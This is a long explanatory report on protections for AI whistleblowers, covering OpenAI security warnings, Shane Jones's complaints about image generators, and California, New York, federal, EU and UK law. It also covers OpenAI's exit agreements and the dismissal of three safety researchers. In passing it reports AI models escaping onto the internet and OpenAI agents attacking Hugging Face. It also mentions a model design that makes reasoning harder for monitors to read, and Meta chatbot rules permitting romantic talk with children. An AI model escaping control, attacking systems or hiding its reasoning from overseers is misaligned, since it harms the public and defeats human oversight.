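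Outside researchers who reported security flaws to OpenAI had similar trouble. 凤凰网 reports that Hacktron, a security company, showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey first belittled its efforts in a shared chat channel, then apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation used OpenAI's official reward programme to report a flaw that exposed users' private chats. The report sat there until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. A new employee with a similar problem might not have friends there to contact.

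In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model because researchers had raised safety concerns. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models after another escape onto the internet. Executives who had refused to slow down for a possible incident came under far more pressure once several had happened.

### Earlier alerts about OpenAI's security

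Reporting to the board doesn't guarantee a better result. In early November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cited five people who said staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and its directors, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of the staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

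These employees wanted the company to keep its secrets better, arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a longer copy of the Reuters report, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the report, three of the sources also said that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews.

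OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and that recent actions showed its programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and that it now reviews its testing tools periodically. One source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, an executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security in August. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents may have prompted the move, though the earlier warnings may also have contributed.

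The Reuters story followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees said they were not surprised, but Radar Digital points out that nobody has shown the practices they criticised made the incident possible. The account of the old warnings is also weaker evidence than the Times story in one respect, because it relies on what five people said about conversations, while the Times had the emails.

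Korbak and colleagues wrote that until their own dismissal, OpenAI employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals had since frightened their former colleagues. If they are right, OpenAI's executives turned down the warnings about monitoring while the company had the open culture that companies often promise.

### From internal reports to a regulator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tried internal channels before he went to public officials. He tested the company's image generator in his own time, though he did not work on it. In December 2023, he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI. After hearing nothing back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. According to Jones, Microsoft's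 legal department then demanded, through his manager, that he delete the letter. He deleted it, but he said the lawyers never sent him the explanation they had promised.

In January 2024, Jones wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI responded that it had investigated his report promptly and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its internal channels so it could test his concerns before he made them public. The recommendation was reasonable in principle, but Jones said he had first reported the problem to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI.

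Jones's next complaint was easier to check. In March, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He said that Microsoft's Copilot Designer produced violent and sexual images in response to harmless prompts, and that the company had refused for months to withdraw it or change its app-store rating, which listed it as suitable for everyone. He also asked the board to order an independent review of how Microsoft handled AI incident reports. The broadcaster CNBC tried some of his prompts and got similar images.

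Within days of CNBC's story, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had listed, although CNBC found that others still produced violent images. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further.

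## Which disclosures the law protects

Shane Jones wrote to the FTC about violent and sexual images that were probably legal. If Microsoft had fired him for it, he might have struggled to find a statute that protected him. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that no federal law covers all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and many states have their own laws. An insider's protection can therefore depend on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells.

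### Five questions to ask of a statute

A disclosure normally has to meet every condition in a statute, so it helps to ask the same questions of each one:

1. Who does it cover? Many statutes protect employees but not self-employed contractors, and few protect outside evaluators.
2. What can they report? Some laws cover only breaches of law, while others also cover dangers that break no law.
3. Whom can they tell? The usual answer is a manager or a public authority.
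4. What must they believe? Good reason to suspect a problem is generally enough, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.
5. What can they get if the company retaliates, and who has to prove why the company acted?

A disclosure that fails any of the first four usually has no protection. An engineer with proof of a crime can lose her protection by sending it to a newspaper rather than a prosecutor. Even if her case is perfect, the law mostly offers a remedy afterwards. The company can still dismiss her, and she may wait years for a court to rule that this was illegal.

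### California's general law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. The text, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects an employee who reports a breach of any state or federal statute, or of any local, state or federal regulation. She can tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She can also testify to a public body holding an inquiry. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach, so she is still protected if she is reasonably mistaken.

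The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that an employer may otherwise argue that a safety researcher who raised a danger was merely doing her work. The section also covers people whom the employer wrongly suspects of reporting and people who refuse to take part in something illegal.

An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, besides her other remedies. The penalty is trivial for a large AI company. The rule in SB 497, a 2023 California law that Ganz and Koch recommend as a model, may be more useful. It presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this with evidence of another reason.

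Self-employed contractors have weaker protection. The Labor Code, as CSU Dominguez Hills quotes it, defines an employee as "any person employed by an employer, private or public". That appears to exclude people who are truly self-employed, although California classes many people as employees whatever their contracts call them. Workers supplied by an outside firm are better protected because section 1102.5 also binds "client employers", broadly the businesses that use such workers. Someone who rates chatbot replies for Meta through a staffing agency may therefore have a claim against Meta as well as the agency.

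The main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it doesn't cover dangers that break no law. LawAI imagines safety tests in which a model, after a little manipulation, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee warns the government. Unless the company has broken some law, the section doesn't protect the employee.

### What SB 53 adds

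SB 53, a California law in force since January 1, 2026, would probably protect that employee. It covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The qualifying risks include biological weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised AI conduct amounting to a cyberattack or a serious crime, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

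The protection is still narrow because, like the Act's internal channel, it applies only to covered employees, the staff who deal with the most serious risks. According to LawAI, an earlier draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Under the final version, an engineer who works on advertising and happens to see an alarming test result may not qualify, and an outside evaluator who ran the test almost certainly doesn't.

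A danger can also be too small, or of the wrong kind, for the law to cover. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage and crippling critical infrastructure. That damage is well short of the $1 billion threshold, so the attacks would qualify only if they also threatened more than 50 people with death or serious injury. LawAI, writing about the earlier draft, gives the example of a model that provides terrorists with excellent guidance on conventional explosives. That could kill hundreds of people, but the enacted list of weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

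In both cases, the employee would do better to look for a promise the company has broken. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. Any employee can report a breach of either rule under section 1102.5, even if their job has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because SB 53 expressly preserves that right. Employees can therefore safely report more when a company breaks its safety promises if those promises are specific.

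Covered employees can take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The attorney general may pass reports on to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get one by filing a request.

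The law is stronger in how it protects an employee than in which disclosures it covers. The employee must first show that her disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask for a court order before the case is decided, and the judge must consider whether the punishment will frighten her colleagues into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend such an order.

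Lawyers disagree about whether she can also recover damages. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, criticises SB 53 for not explicitly authorising compensation for economic harm or distress. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, which advises employers, says employees may pursue damages for any harm. The critics are right about the wording, because the statute mentions lawyers' fees and court orders but not compensation for such harm. It does leave other remedies under state law in place, and an employee who can also sue under section 1102.5 would be wise to do so.

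### New York's broader rule

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but has no whistleblower clause. The original bill protected employees and contractors who reported AI safety risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), lawmakers removed this protection, and the sponsor, Alex Bores, said New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text, leaves rights under other laws intact and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

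Bores had a good case, because the law reproduced in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* is broader than SB 53 in almost every respect. It protects current and former employees, and self-employed contractors with no employees of their own. They can report anything they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic or arise from one of a few listed causes.

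The present wording dates from January 2022. Before then, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, courts routinely dismissed claims when the reported violation didn't create a specific danger to public health. Now either a danger or a breach of law is enough. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a developer that breaches its framework will also breach New York law, so someone who reports the breach should be able to rely on both grounds.

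New York requires whistleblowers to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem, before they go to a public body. They don't have to do this if there is an imminent and serious danger, a likely cover-up, a risk of physical harm, or a supervisor who already knows and won't act. They are also exempt if the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare, which would help someone reporting rules like Meta's.

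Under New York's section 740, a "public body" includes any member of Congress or a state legislature, and their staff. California's section 1102.5 refers only to government agencies and to public bodies conducting an inquiry, so a private letter to a single legislator is safer under the New York law. Whistleblowers have two years to sue under section 740, and those who win can get their jobs back, lost pay and, if the violation was wilful, punitive damages.

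An employee in San Francisco generally can't choose New York's law just because it suits her better. Illinois has a similar standard, which LawAI says protects employees who believe in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger. But most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

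### Securities law and trade secrets

A whistleblower can also use securities law, as Haugen did. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a public company's private contractors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds double back pay, but the court held in 2018 that this Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Under either Act, a whistleblower has to connect the danger to investors, for instance by showing that the company told investors its chatbots were safe for children when it knew otherwise.

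SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by imposing a confidentiality agreement that would impede such communication, even if it never enforces the agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. They also cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so an agreement can comply with it and still restrict what an employee tells other people.

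SB 53 has a similar but narrower provision, which bars frontier developers from signing contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures protected by SB 53 or section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 prohibits only a "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting. LawAI doubts that such wording covers individual non-disclosure agreements, so employees outside the narrow group SB 53 covers may have to rely on a court refusing to enforce their agreements.

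An insider who shows someone a confidential document may also risk liability for disclosing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors. She can therefore show the document to her own lawyer and ask which of these statutes applies before she decides anything else.

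The immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing her. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. An employee who reports an illegal practice by sending the attorney general a thousand files could be immune from a trade secret lawsuit and still give her employer an argument for firing her. She is safer sending only what the agency needs to understand the illegal practice.

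### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap in protection for people who disclose dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 as S.1792 with support from both parties, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country.

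Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, workers could report a breach of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report weak security that might let outsiders steal the company's technology, a complaint some OpenAI employees made before ChatGPT's launch. According to Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the permitted recipients include most federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, Congress, supervisors and company compliance programmes. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No employment contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the dispute into private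 arbitration.

Writing on behalf of two non-profits that support the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (July 2026) proposed a long list of amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They particularly want to remove the words about failing to "appropriately respond". Those words would require an employee to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any action as a response.

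For example, in April 2025 Meta restricted its chatbots' sexual role play on accounts registered to minors, but its rulebook still allowed romantic conversation with children. If an employee had reported the rulebook to a regulator that June and then been dismissed, Meta could have argued that it had already responded appropriately. The employee might well have won, but only after a dispute about the quality of Meta's safeguards, though the case was supposed to be about her dismissal.

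Several of the other proposals would bring in people and pressures that the bill misses:

- Outside evaluators would gain protection if a company had given them access under a written agreement. At present the bill reaches only the company's own employees and contractors.
- Reports of breaches of state AI laws would count. Without this change, someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would need to find a federal violation or a substantial danger as well.
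- Back pay would explicitly include shares and similar compensation. Self-reported figures put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, and courts have not settled whether a dismissed whistleblower can recover shares she had not yet earned.
- Cancelling a worker's visa sponsorship in response to a disclosure would count as retaliation, and the worker could stay in the country while the complaint was pending.
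- The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that would be up to $50 million.

Luskin has suggested a further change that would protect employees who report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures, as with the rushed tests of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. This would give employees nationwide roughly the same protection that SB 53 and section 1102.5 together provide in California.

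The bill had not passed by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve it. They thought its best chance was as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had introduced nearly identical protections as such an amendment in June. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. The committee's brief announcement doesn't mention whistleblowers, so anyone hoping to rely on the amendment would need to check that the text includes it and that the bill has become law.

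The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below Grassley's. Two narrower bills, both called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would protect people who report illegal exports of AI chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026).

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, self-employed workers, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and the staff of contractors if they learned of the problem through work and had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. If the employer punishes them after a report, the law presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its decision. Each member state has its own version, so the details vary.

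The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, so it does not cover every danger. It began protecting reports about breaches of the AI Act on August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Before then, a report about AI had to concern an area already on the list, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

The European Commission had already opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, without going through a national authority. For about eight months, a person could report a breach through this tool and have no protection under the directive if her employer found out.

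The directive also requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and generally to give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch argue that deadlines matter because potential whistleblowers are deterred mainly by the belief that nobody will act. SB 53 requires monthly updates from the company's internal channel but sets no similar deadline for the attorney general.

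In the United Kingdom, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is lawful and affects only one person. Workers can report to their employer or to a regulator on an official list, if the matter is within that regulator's remit. The Act covers many contractors who do the work personally, but not those who run their own businesses and have the company as a client. A contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

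### Telling a reporter

None of the American statutes described above protects an AI employee who reports a danger directly to the press. Courts can apply this limit strictly, as in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. They argued that a newspaper article could bring the information to the authorities' attention. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them because Sarbanes-Oxley's list of permitted recipients does not include the press.

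SB 53 prohibits agreements that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, which don't include disclosures to the public. Bloomberg Government misleadingly describes the law as prohibiting confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. An employee who relied on that description could lose her job with little legal recourse.

A disclosure can be legal without being protected. Someone who describes a danger to a reporter without revealing a trade secret or breaking a contract may have broken no law, but most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a particular disclosure will qualify.

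An employee who reports to a regulator first may be protected for that report, but the protection doesn't extend to a later conversation with a journalist. The leak may even make it harder to win a case about the report, since the company can say that it dismissed her for the leak and would have done so without the report. She would then need evidence that the regulator's involvement contributed to the dismissal, such as an angry email sent before the article appeared.

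The EU directive protects public disclosure, including to the press, under certain conditions. A person who has reported to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, can go public if nobody takes appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. She can go public without reporting to an authority if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, if she reasonably fears retaliation for reporting to the authority, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because it is colluding with the company. The UK has a broadly similar route, but the worker must not act for personal gain and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances.

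Gitau and colleagues want the American bill to include conditions much like the EU's, with an exception for classified information. Ganz and Koch helped write that proposal, but in their own guide, published the same month, they advise against protecting public disclosure on the grounds that it would be unprecedented in the US. This overstates the novelty, since federal employees already have some protection when they speak to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. Extending this protection to employees of private companies, which have trade secrets and competitors, would be new.

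### The Meta rulebook under each law

Suppose Meta's old rule on romantic conversation with children were still in force. An employee who works on the chatbots reports it to a regulator and later tells a reporter. A self-employed contractor does the same. The table assumes that each works where the law in question applies and chooses a suitable regulator.

| Law | Employee tells a regulator | Contractor tells a regulator | Either tells a reporter |
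|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Protected with reasonable cause to believe the rule breaks a law, such as one against deceiving consumers | Probably unprotected if truly self-employed | Unprotected |
| SB 53 | Unprotected; the harm is not catastrophic, and the job probably doesn't qualify | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| New York section 740 (the RAISE Act has no clause of its own) | Probably protected, without having to tell a supervisor first | Probably protected, if the contractor employs nobody | Unprotected |
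| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Protected if the report to the SEC reasonably alleges that Meta misled investors | Doubtful, though Rule 21F-17 still bars contracts that impede the report | Unprotected |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Immune from trade secret claims if reporting a suspected breach of law in confidence; no protection from dismissal | Same as the employee | No immunity |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably protected, unless Meta shows that it responded appropriately | Same as the employee | Unprotected |
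| EU directive | Protected with reasonable grounds to believe the rule breaches the AI Act or another listed law | Same as the employee | Protected if the conditions for public disclosure are met |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Protected with a reasonable belief that the rule endangers children | Often protected, depending on the working arrangement | Protected only under stricter conditions |

The employee's best argument in California would probably be that Meta deceived parents. Meta assured them in its parents' guide that its AI tools came with guidelines, and few parents would have guessed that those guidelines allowed a chatbot to flirt with their child. She would need reasonable cause to believe that this broke consumer law, but she wouldn't have to prove that it did. A complaint about the same document that simply called the rule disgusting would be much riskier.

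She would find other pages of the rulebook harder to report. The rule that let a chatbot claim that doctors treat colon cancer with crystals could do serious harm, but Meta warned users that information might be inaccurate, and it is not obvious which law the rule broke. In New York, she could report it as a danger to public health, but in California she might have no protected way to report it. SB 53 would not help her with either passage. Even if bad medical advice killed more than 50 people, the deaths would probably not arise from a single incident, and the law's list of qualifying conduct does not include misleading patients.

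### How broad should the protection be?

Companies have a fair argument for keeping these laws narrow. LawAI warns that if a statute protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain its rivals' model weights and research by hiring their staff. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Companies want to know in advance which disclosures they must tolerate. A broad law could tempt employees who expect to be dismissed for poor work to report a vague danger first. LawAI thinks SB 53's sponsors drafted it to minimise controversy, and a narrow law is better than none if a broader bill would fail.

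Security concerns are a good reason to limit who can receive a disclosure, but a weaker reason to limit its subject. If employees can take secrets only to a government office that handles them securely, competitors learn nothing, however many people the danger might kill. LawAI proposes this compromise, and the federal bill mostly follows it, protecting disclosures about a wide range of dangers but not disclosures to the press.

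Numerical thresholds are also less certain than they look. An employee who finds a flaw before release can't know whether it will injure 40 people or 60, so under SB 53 she has to make a forecast that her company's own risk team might get wrong. Federal employees have relied on the vaguer-sounding standard of "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and courts have had many chances to interpret it. Narrow definitions can also defeat good claims on technicalities. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress had to amend the law to include subsidiaries.

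Weak claims are a drawback of the broader laws, but these laws also limit them. A whistleblower must reasonably believe there is a specific danger, and the employer can still dismiss her for unrelated reasons if it can prove them. In New York, a court can order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if her case had no basis in law or fact. This rule might also deter some people with good cases, so Ganz and Koch would let only employees recover their legal costs.

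Even the broader standard gives weak protection to people who warn early, and this is hard to fix. Bullock and Arnold accept that the federal bill probably wouldn't protect someone who reports "highly speculative future harms". A company lawyer could have put an employee's warning about unmonitored tests in that category until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, after which the same warning would have looked specific and well founded. The first people to notice a new kind of danger will often have the least evidence for it, so a law that requires a specific danger will protect them less than colleagues who repeat the warning later.

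## Contracts, leak investigations and dismissals

Most insiders think about their contract and their job before they think about section 1102.5. The best-documented cases of pressure on both come from OpenAI, partly because several former employees have publicly described how the company treated them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, which they earn gradually, and they normally keep whatever has vested even if they resign. But in May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a release containing a lifelong non-disparagement clause. If they refused, or signed and later criticised the company, they could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had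 signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign. He expected refusing to cost him nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth by his estimate. Signing would have barred him from criticising even a product launch he had read about in a newspaper.

OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the clause allowing it to do so could keep people quiet without being used, because a former employee would have had to risk most of her savings to find out whether the company would enforce it. OpenAI was also privately owned, so staff could usually turn their equity into cash only at sales the company organised, and Vox found that the company could exclude former employees from them.

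After the first story, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. He may not have read the relevant pages, but his signature made it harder to blame junior staff. Within about a week, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return. Kokotajlo could therefore criticize the company and keep his equity.

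Publicity may have worked so fast because OpenAI only had to drop a clause that it said it had never enforced, not delay a product.

Other terms remained in dispute. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegal (Press Herald, 2024). According to The Washington Post, which obtained their letter, the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements probably broke the SEC's rule against impeding such reports. The same month, Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter asking whether OpenAI followed the non-retaliation rules it set for its own suppliers.

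### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo signed it by name, but six others stayed anonymous. The signatories argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

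They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
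4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first was the easiest to grant, and OpenAI had already largely done so. California's SB 53 has since made part of the second compulsory, although the internal channel it requires doesn't reach an independent organisation.

The fourth is much harder for a company to accept. An employer that accepted it would have to tolerate the publication of confidential material, and the employee would often decide whether the other processes had failed. The EU directive deals with this by setting a time limit for the authority's response. The letter set none, so an impatient employee and a slow but honest company could both believe they had complied.

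### Three dismissals in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. They also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

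The main accounts of their dismissal are Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The table separates claims neither side disputes from allegations.

| Date in 2026 | Undisputed | Alleged or reported | Unknown |
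|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, with Korbak as its contact | Korbak says he followed company policy as it then stood | What the written policy on contact with METR said |
| September 1 | The Information, a news site, published an article on the design of OpenAI's Astra model | OpenAI reportedly suspected a leak; the three deny being the source | Who the source was |
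| Later in September | | OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats | What the chats said |
| About October 1 | OpenAI dismissed all three | OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information | Which information, and which rule each person broke |
| October 8 and 9 | The three published a letter, and OpenAI defended its decision | The three say the dismissals are frightening their former colleagues | What OpenAI's investigation found in detail |
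| October 29 | Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman | They call the three "apparent whistleblowers" | |
| November 13 | OpenAI's answers to the House Democrats were due | | Whether OpenAI answered, and whether any of the three has taken legal action |

When the news broke, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its policies on information. In a post on October 9, quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said its conclusion followed "a thorough investigation". In a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what any of the three did.

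### What each researcher says

The three say they were given different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, but OpenAI may have objected to what he told METR or which channel he used, rather than to the contact itself. Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it, and that he made every effort to follow them. OpenAI told Forlini about violations of clear policies and did not link the dismissals to METR.

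Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He was then told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

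This account leaves room for honest disagreement. Balesni accepts that he shared materials, and he seems to have decided for himself which details were sensitive. He may have judged well, but someone who badly wants an agreement between companies is not the ideal person to decide how much to reveal to get one. It would help to know whether a manager saw the edited versions before Balesni shared them outside the company.

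Wang's case seems to have little to do with outsiders. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had let her see the executive's messages so that she could help with hiring. Once that need had passed, she told the IT department to end the arrangement, but it never did. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. OpenAI should have records of both requests, so this is probably the easiest of the three accounts to check.

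The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo. The three say OpenAI never asked them about it, so they had no chance to respond. If the memo influenced the decision, the investigation was less thorough than OpenAI claimed.

### The Signal chats

About three weeks after the dismissals, the Journal reported on messages between the researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of giving him details of its internal model designs. According to the Journal, the company's security team found that some of the researchers had written to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with disappearing messages turned on.

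Korbak's contact with METR was different because OpenAI had invited METR in. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI had authorised anyone to discuss model designs with Greenblatt. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Many people who work on security routinely use disappearing messages, even though they look suspicious. Using them shows only that somebody didn't want the conversation to last. The deletion may also have destroyed the best evidence for either side. For example, if the messages contained nothing confidential, the researchers can no longer use them to prove it.

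The people suspected of the leak had an obvious connection to its subject. The Information's article was about a technique in Astra that reportedly improves performance while making the model's reasoning less visible. Korbak had been investigating why Astra models were harder to monitor, so any competent search for the source would have included him. But he and his colleagues also had a reason not to leak the story. They say the article undermined their efforts to agree limits on such designs with other companies.

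California restricts employers' requests to see an employee's personal phone, but section 980 of its Labor Code lets them ask for personal messages that they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. They may use the messages only for that investigation or a related proceeding. An employee who unlocks her phone could also expose people who have nothing to do with the investigation, such as a colleague who has raised a concern in confidence.

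### The letter from House Democrats

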